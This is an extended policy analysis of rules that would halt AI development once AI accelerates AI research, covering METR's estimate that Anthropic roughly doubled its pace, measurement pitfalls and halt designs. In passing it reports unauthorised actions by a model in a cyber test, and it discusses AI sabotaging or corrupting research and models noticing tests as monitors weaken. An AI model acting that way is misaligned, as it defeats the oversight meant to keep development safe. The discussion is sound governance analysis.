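METR's data on Anthropic already allow such an argument. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a substantial jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well. Testing more versions of each model would be of limited help. Two of the unreleased models seem to be versions of public ones, with scores less than two points apart, so they add little independent evidence of a trend.

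Outsiders may miss a bend in the trend if they can test only public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace, could account for the results from Anthropic's public models alone. Adding recent internal models makes that explanation much less plausible and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. A company could therefore delay a trigger by keeping its best models out of the index, unless the rule required it to test them as soon as it had trained them.

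A steeper slope can have causes other than AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that faster growth in training compute could not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Compute for experiments is harder to account for. If AI makes researchers more productive and the company therefore buys them more chips, the productivity gain and the chips both contribute to the extra progress. Tadepalli counts the added compute separately, which brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. One could also credit that compute to AI, because the company would have had less reason to buy it otherwise. A rule needs to choose between these methods in advance, since the choice alone could decide whether a halt begins.

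The tests are another source of error. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular coding test. Test scores therefore make the models look more useful than they are, but this would distort the slope only if the gap between scores and useful work were growing or shrinking. Tests also become too easy and have to be replaced. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

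All of this adds to the detection lag. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even almost four months later and with extensive private data, METR could not give a firmer answer.

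### Fourteen metrics and who could collect them

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking 14 metrics because no single one is reliable enough. It recommends that companies collect most of them, governments set up confidential reporting, and outside organisations design surveys and make estimates from public information. The table summarises these proposals and the paper's judgement of how feasible and commercially sensitive each metric would be.

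| Metric | Who could collect it | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Companies and outside testers | High | Low |
| Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Companies and outside researchers | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| How often oversight catches planned sabotage | Companies | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Companies and outside testers | High | Low to moderate |
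| Compute needed to reach a given score | Companies and outside researchers | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff views on productivity | Companies, using surveys that outsiders design | High | Low |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Companies, with confidential reports to governments | Low to moderate | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Companies, using software that outsiders build | Moderate | Low to moderate |
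| Defects in AI's research output | Companies | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Companies, with confidential reports to governments | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Companies, or outsiders from public sources | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| How companies divide compute among uses | Companies, with reports to governments and outside estimates | Moderate to high | High |
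| Compute's share of research spending | Companies, with confidential reports to governments | High | Moderate |
| Actions AI may take without human approval | Companies | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The compute needed to reach a given score comes closest to measuring the pace of software progress. But it would not show whether AI caused that progress, and it could miss gains in the best score any model can reach.

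Several of the other metrics are easy to misread. Compute's share of research spending may rise because AI is replacing staff, or because chips have become more expensive. The number of researchers may grow even as AI takes over more work, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. For example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its output increased, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

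The choice of metrics also affects how much warning a halt rule would give, because most of the 14 metrics record automation that has already happened. These slower metrics could still be useful after a halt had begun. For example, a test of research ability, such as one of Davidson's warning signs, might trigger a halt. If later evidence from spending, staff time and compute efficiency showed no speedup, the halt could end sooner.

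### Incentives to misreport

Companies today have an incentive to describe their research as fast, because speed impresses investors and potential hires. A halt rule would reverse that incentive, as Anthropic's old commitment to pause did. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention.

A company could avoid or delay a halt without falsifying any data. It could choose a period of faster progress as its baseline or attribute more of the speedup to chips. It could also postpone a test, or have a person approve each result so that the work no longer counted as fully automated. Staff might give cautious estimates in surveys if they knew that higher ones could stop their projects.

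Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how open to interpretation a result near a threshold can be. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version acknowledged that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

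Anthropic's estimate was below two, and it disclosed the uncertainty to METR, so this does not show that it misled anyone on purpose. But if a factor of two had required a halt, that difference in wording could have decided whether the company had to stop. A company just below a sharp threshold has a strong incentive to make small choices of method that keep its estimate there.

Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations check companies' figures or collect some of the data themselves, following a common procedure. These organisations would need the right to publish their own estimates. Fixing the baseline and the calculation before anyone knows the result would also help. If the rule presumed a doubling whenever the data could not exclude one, a company would gain nothing by keeping its data poor.

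Even honest measurements may stop reflecting the danger that a trigger is supposed to track. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom argued that a more concrete red line for automated research would be less connected to the risk of an intelligence explosion. They also note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has specified what values of its published automation metrics would lead to limits on development.

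Their own proposal, the comprehension audit, would test how well people understand the research rather than how fast it moves. Independent auditors would choose an important piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If they did not understand it well enough, they would have to pause the work, and any release that depended on it, until they did. Such audits would be harder to manipulate through the choice of a baseline. But a company could double its pace and still pass, so audits would protect human oversight without necessarily leaving more time to respond.

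### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has also suggested a measure that does not depend on speed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), he suggested perplexity as the measure for a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Altman and Brockman, who lead the company, proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI developers agree on these limits and that a developer demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. In September, Pachocki had argued that further scaling should depend on whether developers can show that their systems remain safe and under human control, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) reports.

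Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing each time among eight equally likely options. Better predictions lower perplexity, so a limit would bar developers from going below a set perplexity without stronger safeguards.

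A limit based on perplexity would avoid many of the problems with measuring speed. It needs no historical baseline, and developers would not have to determine whether an improvement came from AI or extra chips. They could also check each model as soon as it was trained, without waiting for several more to establish a trend. But a perplexity score would not show how soon the next model might arrive. If one company reached the limit after a year of ordinary research and another after a month of largely automated work, the rule would treat them alike, even though the second left much less time to react.

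Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The skills that models learn through reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training, need not make them better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore stop pre-training just short of the limit and use the remaining compute for reinforcement learning in coding and research. The resulting model might speed up AI research considerably and still comply with the perplexity limit.

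## Whether the twofold threshold was crossed in 2026

The first practical test of a speed milestone came at Anthropic. In February 2026, the company considered the risk from automated research very low. METR then spent eleven weeks examining how fast the company's research was progressing, and on 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

### The February and August risk reports

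In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Much of the evidence was private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey.

METR judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey itself had weaknesses, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. That omission matters most for a speed milestone, because a company that looks only for full automation could reach a twofold speedup without checking for it.

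METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. Without this later evidence, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. The absence of public reports was useful evidence because many people outside Anthropic could try the model. It would be much weaker evidence for a model that only Anthropic's staff used.

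The August report covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. By then the question had changed from whether AI could replace researchers to whether it had doubled their pace. The public version of the report put the speedup below twofold with more confidence than the private version did.

Anthropic's other public figures were lower still. Mowshowitz cites two, at least 1.5 in late September and about 1.7, from the documents the company publishes with new models. Someone who followed only the public figures would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic privately did.

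According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra reports that in the first week of November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its two assessments on 5 November.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

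METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the main assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup and its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data.

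The unreleased models were an important part of the evidence. Anthropic told METR when each one became available to most employees, so METR could place it on the same timeline as the public models. But METR worked from records and interviews, and Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about this. METR disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that member's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

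Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable answers. The table shows how much the estimates vary.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
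| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of the team, using all the evidence | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The confidence interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how difficult the tests are. Changing the assumed spread of difficulty produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone are therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to a near-tripling of the pace.

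The 1.4 figure raises a different problem. The index infers each test's difficulty from how models perform on it, so the choice of models can shift the whole scale. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first explanation would presumably favour the lower estimate, and the second the higher one. If a rule doesn't specify whose models to include, the same data could support opposite conclusions about whether the threshold was crossed.

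Other uncertainties could make the acceleration look larger or smaller than it was. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Its models now score near the maximum on many of the tests, which makes the recent pace harder to measure.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

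If the pace was 1.9 times the old one and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, the research speedup from AI was about 1.6, which is less than a doubling. The increase was 0.9, and AI's share of it was about 0.72. Without AI, the pace would therefore have been about 1.2 times the old one, and 1.9 divided by 1.2 is about 1.6. This assumes that progress would otherwise have continued steadily. If ideas were getting harder to find and progress would have slowed without AI, the research speedup was larger.

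METR also asked whether the acceleration was likely to continue. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters at least as much to the timing argument as the doubling does.

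### What the public cannot check

The finding about bottlenecks is one of the hardest for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted the details. Anthropic also redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several important intermediate measures and the forecasts. METR was free to state its broadest conclusions and to describe the missing material in general terms. The public part of the case is therefore the benchmark figures, while most of the evidence METR found more informative is private.

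Seeing the redacted evidence would not necessarily settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. But other experts could have proposed their own interpretations if they had seen it. Without it, they cannot tell whether METR was justified in moving from a benchmark range of 1.1 to 2.9 to an overall judgement of about two. They also cannot examine METR's reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI.

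Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories. This concern is reasonable on safety grounds too, since publishing a method for accelerating AI research would help more companies reach the milestone. It justifies keeping the details from competitors, but not necessarily from a government body that could keep them confidential. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

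Even this limited evidence was unusual. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that information about AI's capabilities and risks has come mainly from the companies. METR, by contrast, is a nonprofit funded by donations, and Anthropic invited it in. Under a binding halt rule, a company might be less willing to invite anyone whose findings could stop its work.

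### Had Anthropic crossed the line?

Cotra concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy, without having seen the private evidence, that the company had already crossed its threshold. METR's central estimates come close to the doubling the policy requires and easily meet its condition about automation's role. Cotra considers this a more important development in AI risk than the attack on Hugging Face.

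The weak point in this reading is the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with an average over about 19 months, whereas Anthropic's policy uses the fastest pace the company had sustained before AI contributed much. If that pace was 20% faster than the average, progress would have to reach 2.4 times the average to meet the threshold, well above METR's 1.9. No public evidence shows how large the difference is. Cotra's conclusion is plausible, but METR's figure does not establish it.

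METR was more cautious in its review of the August risk report, calling an earlier crossing, by 15 July, no more than plausible. Anthropic's position changed within days. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's filing of 10 November settled the matter under its policy, which counts an expected doubling, but not whether the pace had already doubled in July or October.

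A company selling shares must warn investors about material risks, so it has a legal reason not to understate them. It may also benefit from telling investors that its research is accelerating. Either incentive could make Anthropic more willing to announce the threshold in the filing than in a risk report, where the main consequence was more safety work, but neither is evidence that the determination was wrong.

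Whether METR's figures would have triggered a halt depends on the rule. The table applies four thresholds to METR's main estimate and to its estimate with other developers' models. For software progress, it assumes that training compute stayed on its earlier trend and that software previously accounted for between half and two-thirds of overall progress. For AI's contribution, it assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration under both estimates.

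| Threshold | If the overall pace was 1.9 times the old one | If it was 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress at twice its old pace (Davidson) | Crossed, at 2.4 to 2.8 times | Not crossed, at 1.6 to 1.8 times |
| Overall progress at twice its old pace (Anthropic, observed) | Just short, or further short with a faster baseline | Not crossed |
| Research speedup of two | Not crossed, at about 1.6 | Not crossed, at about 1.3 |
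| Progress at five times its 2024 pace (OpenAI's Critical level) | Far short | Far short |

On METR's main estimate, Davidson's proposal would therefore have called for a halt unless Anthropic already had strong protections. The comparison is rough because Davidson's baseline is 2020–23 rather than 2024–25. OpenAI's rule would have allowed work to continue for a long time. "The twofold threshold" is ambiguous, and this mattered in practice in 2026 because software progress could have more than doubled while AI's own contribution to the overall pace was still well below a factor of two.

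### Google DeepMind's different answer

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant "end-to-end" acceleration of its own AI research and development, meaning across the whole process. It also finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

AI's share of the coding had nonetheless risen quickly. AI did most of the work (measured as nearly 75% involvement) on about 44% of code changes in April and 91% by September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. If both Google's figures and its conclusion are right, AI can take over most of a company's coding in five months without greatly accelerating the company's research. A milestone based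 on AI's share of the code would have given a very different signal from one based on research speed.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, then seemed to contradict the report. In a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks.

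The two statements could both be true. In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Faisal (2026) describes AI helping researchers design, tune and debug new models, and notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran on its own. AI can be a major factor in a company's progress without doubling its pace. Four releases in five weeks are also weak evidence of faster research, because the models were variants that balanced speed and depth differently. The interview came more than a month after the report, and AI's contribution may have grown in that time.

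An outsider could draw different conclusions from the two statements about whether Google was near a milestone. A safety report and a newspaper interview have different purposes, and neither follows METR's method. Nobody outside Google has published a comparable assessment of its research, so there is no good way to tell whether the two companies differ as much as their statements suggest.

### Should one company's milestone bind the others?

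If Anthropic's research had doubled in pace and Google's had not, a halt rule would have to specify who must stop. Anthropic has the strongest evidence of acceleration, but Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest competitor needed three months to reach Anthropic's position, and the same level of AI sped up its research as much, it would then cross the milestone too. Stopping only Anthropic would therefore delay the dangerous stage by about three months, and the company in front might then be a less careful one.

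Binding every company would avoid this problem, but it would stop some companies that had not accelerated, based on evidence they could not examine. In November 2026, that would have meant halting Google's work because of figures that Anthropic had mostly redacted. A company that was falling behind would also have an incentive to declare that it had reached the milestone in order to stop its rivals, and all the others would press a company that was ahead not to declare anything.

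A better rule would require every frontier company to undergo the same assessment immediately after the first credible crossing. A common halt would then apply to companies that had reached the milestone or were likely to reach it before a halt could be arranged. This would cover a competitor three months behind but not a small laboratory three years behind. However, assessing each company as thoroughly as METR assessed Anthropic would take at least eleven weeks unless evaluators had already been working there.

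A common assessment would also help to interpret the 1.4 estimate. That figure is still METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, and it shows only that the estimate changes when the analysis includes more companies, not that other companies were advancing at 1.4 times their old pace. A rule would have to account for that change before it could compare companies.

### What Anthropic did next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and it wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes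 him as saying that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

The delay came before any harm from the model, as supporters of milestone triggers would want. But Amodei cited standards of security and alignment, and did not present the delay as a consequence of the acceleration threshold. Anthropic delayed the run in the same month that it announced it had met the threshold, though this timing does not show that one caused the other.

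In the same essay, Amodei said the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses new frontier models in capabilities research was an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait far too short. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits would total only 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each one.

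AI development would not stop completely during a waiting period, because staff could keep using the previous AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days in a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The delay is short because the best AI model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

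The group's estimate for the training delay is much lower. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that postponing one pre-training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The gain is small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods with existing models, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find.

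By comparison, the group expects that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout a takeoff, full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait is the shorter measure but has the larger effect because it recurs with each new model and restricts the research itself. A halt that stopped only large training runs could therefore leave much of the feedback loop intact.

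These figures come from one group's model, and small changes in its assumptions could change them considerably. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The group also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, so it has little reason to consider a six-week delay significant, although it calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible".

Amodei describes the six weeks as very substantial in a race where US companies are only a few months apart. This could be true commercially even if Lifland is right, since customers may receive the next model six weeks late while research inside the company continues. A reader replying to StanislavKrym points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could slow its progress for longer than the training delay does, and the estimate of two to three days doesn't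 include this effect.

### When a halt would have begun

When a twofold rule would have taken effect in 2026 depends largely on how much proof it required. If it had presumed a doubling whenever the evidence could not rule one out, a halt could have begun by August, when Anthropic privately considered it plausible that the factor exceeded two. A rule based on METR's best overall judgement would have triggered a halt around the beginning of November, assuming that "about twice" was enough. A rule that required the whole 95% confidence interval to be above two would not have triggered a halt, because the lower end was 1.5.

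Anthropic's actual rule took effect on 10 November. If its models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR thinks plausible, the detection lag was almost four months. In the timing argument's illustrative example with strong feedback, a lag that long would have used up about half of the lead time. Nobody knows whether the feedback at Anthropic was that strong, and the absence of a catastrophe in those four months does not settle the question.

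Anthropic's policy does not require a halt at this threshold, so faster detection would not have produced one. Anthropic chose the baseline, judged the evidence and decided how much of it others could see. Its research continued after it concluded that it had met the threshold. It later delayed training, but that was a separate, voluntary decision. For a milestone to stop development, a rule would have to set the standard of proof, name the judge and specify the consequence before the first disputed estimate.

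## What a halt would stop, what it would buy and what would end it

A rule requiring a company to halt must specify which work to stop. The companies' own halts in 2026 were narrow. According to Nolan (2026), Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in AISI's cyber test. OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack also covered only some of its training. Such halts give staff time to repair a fault, whereas a milestone halt is meant to interrupt the feedback between AI and AI research. It could fail to do that even if it stopped a lot of work.

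### Which activities keep the feedback going

A company that stopped releasing models to the public could continue its research at the same pace or faster, because chips that would have served customers could run experiments instead. A halt on release can prevent misuse, but it doesn't stop the company from using its models to develop better ones.

A halt on large training runs, such as Anthropic's six-week delay, weakens the feedback by postponing the next model. But staff and AI agents can keep testing ideas on small models and use the better methods they find in the next large run.

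Stopping experiments would do more, because researchers can't tell which ideas work without trying them. But safety researchers need experiments too, and an inspector may be unable to tell the two kinds of work apart. To address this, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute, eventually perhaps 25%, to safety research and to publish nearly all the code and results. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. However, staff might avoid testing their real production methods, which would make the safety research less relevant.

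The most direct way to break the feedback loop is to stop using AI in capabilities research. People could still do the research, so progress would continue at roughly its old pace. In a milder version, companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Like Anthropic's 14-day wait, this would slow a fast takeoff more than ordinary progress, so people who doubt a takeoff is coming would have less reason to object. To enforce either version, auditors would have to examine what AI agents were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research.

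| Halt on | What continues | Effect on the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Release to the public | All research inside the company | None |
| Large training runs | Algorithm work and small experiments, with AI's help | Weakens it, while better methods accumulate |
| Capability experiments | Theory, safety research and use of existing models | Stops most of it, if inspectors can identify the experiments |
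| Use of AI in capabilities research | Research by people, and training runs | Breaks it, but progress continues at about the old pace |

A government could also stop several of these activities at once by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Companies would keep earning revenue but have no chips left for training or experiments. The AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap. It has loopholes, since companies might generate training data in advance and their engineers could still make models more efficient. The group would also bar companies from training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data, because they could use either to do research while serving customers.

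### Six months at a doubled pace

Suppose AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, and every frontier company then halts for six months. Without the halt, they would have made as much progress in those six months as they used to make in a year. How much of that progress the halt prevents depends on what the companies accumulate during it.

In one version of Cotra's calculation, extra computing power used to supply half of a normal year's progress and still supplies the same amount, while software now supplies three times as much as before. On these assumptions, three of the 12 months' worth of progress at stake would have come from computing power and nine from software.

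If algorithm work continues at half speed during the halt, researchers still find 4.5 months' worth of software improvements. If the companies also keep buying chips, they gain another three months' worth of progress. They then restart with 7.5 of the 12 months' worth ready to use, so the halt has prevented only 4.5 months' worth, which they make up in two and a quarter months at the doubled pace.

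| What happens during the six months | Progress saved up for the restart | Progress prevented | Delay to later AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm work at full speed, chip purchases continue | 12 months' worth | None | None |
| Algorithm work at half speed, chip purchases continue | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 months |
| People work on algorithms without AI, chip purchases continue | 6 | 6 | 3 months |
| Algorithm work at half speed, chip purchases stop | 4.5 | 7.5 | 3.75 months |
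| Algorithm work and chip purchases both stop | None | 12 | 6 months |

These figures probably understate the delay, because a company can't use all its accumulated progress at once. It has to train a model first, and some methods that worked in small experiments will fail in a large run. The table also leaves out a benefit to safety researchers. If nobody trains a stronger model for six months, they can study the existing ones without having to start again on a new model every few weeks. But the more progress companies accumulate during the halt, the bigger the jump in capability when they restart.

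### What Davidson would require in that time

Davidson's halt has no fixed length. A company may continue once it has certain safeguards, which he sketches in his note for Forethought.

Davidson argues that an AI developer must protect its model weights against a well-resourced state and against its own most capable AI, because the world might need to halt AI development altogether. This could happen, for instance, if nobody finds an alignment method that keeps working as systems improve. A halt would be much harder to arrange if an incautious government had stolen the weights.

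The company must also ensure that a misaligned model is not corrupting the research to make its successors misaligned. Davidson would combine alignment training, monitoring and limits on what AI can do inside the company, such as a ban on running code on large clusters of chips. He wants these measures to be good enough to "guarantee" that the research is not corrupted, and far better than those in place when he wrote in 2025.

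Finally, a responsible outside organisation must approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly, through a process that the public can follow. This should lead to better decisions and reassure competitors, who might otherwise take risks because they assume the leader is being reckless.

Davidson gives lower priority to a speed limit, under which a company estimates how fast it can safely advance with its current procedures and commits not to go faster. Without a limit, progress could be too fast for the company's safety tests to keep up and leave whistleblowers too little time to speak up. He would allow an exception if keeping to the limit meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, but he makes no such exception for security, protection against corrupted research or outside approval. He also tentatively suggests that companies use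 more than twice as much compute to run AI on alignment as on capabilities.

A company could probably arrange outside approval and a speed limit within six months, especially if it had chosen the reviewers beforehand. It could also search its recent code and training data for signs of sabotage. Security against attacks by states would be harder, since the AI Futures Project considers US companies far from achieving it. A guarantee against corrupted research looks harder still, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and monitors are becoming less reliable. A company that applied Davidson's conditions strictly might therefore still be halted after six months, even if it had worked hard throughout.

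### A month, a year or decades

A much shorter halt could give governments time to negotiate. Under one proposal, the United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier development for a month when an "intelligence explosion" begins. A panel of leading experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when it had begun. During the month, the US would host a convention to draft treaties on AI and on problems that rapid technological progress might create, such as new weapons, claims to resources in space and threats to democracy once AI can replace soldiers and police. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused as well.

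A month is too short to develop new safeguards, and the halt ends on a set date unless the convention extends it, so its value depends on the agreements it produces. Negotiators would have to do most of the drafting beforehand, as they often do for a new constitution. The proposal's author acknowledges that the plan would not help in a takeoff lasting only days or weeks, and that a month may be too long if the leading country is barely ahead, but he expects neither situation.

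How long one country can halt alone depends on its lead. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that leading US companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project estimates the US lead in capability at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Chinese progress would slow too, because Chinese companies learn much from American models and methods.

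Lifland and his colleagues therefore want the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. They think that making the risk very small would take many years, and that only an international agreement could provide that time. They read Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's longer plan, which would delay superintelligence until 2040.

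The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, proposes a halt that might last even longer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until researchers have "justified confidence" that they can resume without catastrophic risk, which could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a treaty for such a halt, led by the US and China.

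The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring. Governments would locate both existing and new AI chips, and anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

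The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would undermine the limits on compute. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, after a little over four years a run too small to require approval could match the largest run that the treaty originally allowed. Progress could also come in leaps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Governments would try to detect banned research through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with the thousands or tens of thousands of people who have the necessary skills.

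Governments probably couldn't maintain a halt for decades. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a violator with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a halted leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. This progress would probably slow during a halt, since researchers would have less compute for experiments. But Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret algorithm research everywhere would itself be frightening. He expects a large coalition could enforce limits on compute for at least a few years. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

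The table compares the main designs.

| Design | What stops | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | One company's AI development | No fixed length | The company has the required safeguards |
| One-month convention | Frontier development in the US and participating countries | One month, with a possible extension | The date |
| AI Futures Project's domestic pause | All US frontier work except serving customers | About a year at most if China continues | A switch to looser limits, or China catching up |
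| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and capabilities research worldwide | Possibly decades | Reliable alignment methods, strong controls on misuse and a monitored global project |

Scher and colleagues want the treaty to stop development before AI can automate AI research, so it is not a milestone halt. They argue that once such a system exists, governments must control how people use it as well as limit training. A halt that starts at a twofold speedup would therefore have to restrict the use of models that companies already have from its first day, which is more intrusive than stopping companies from training new ones.

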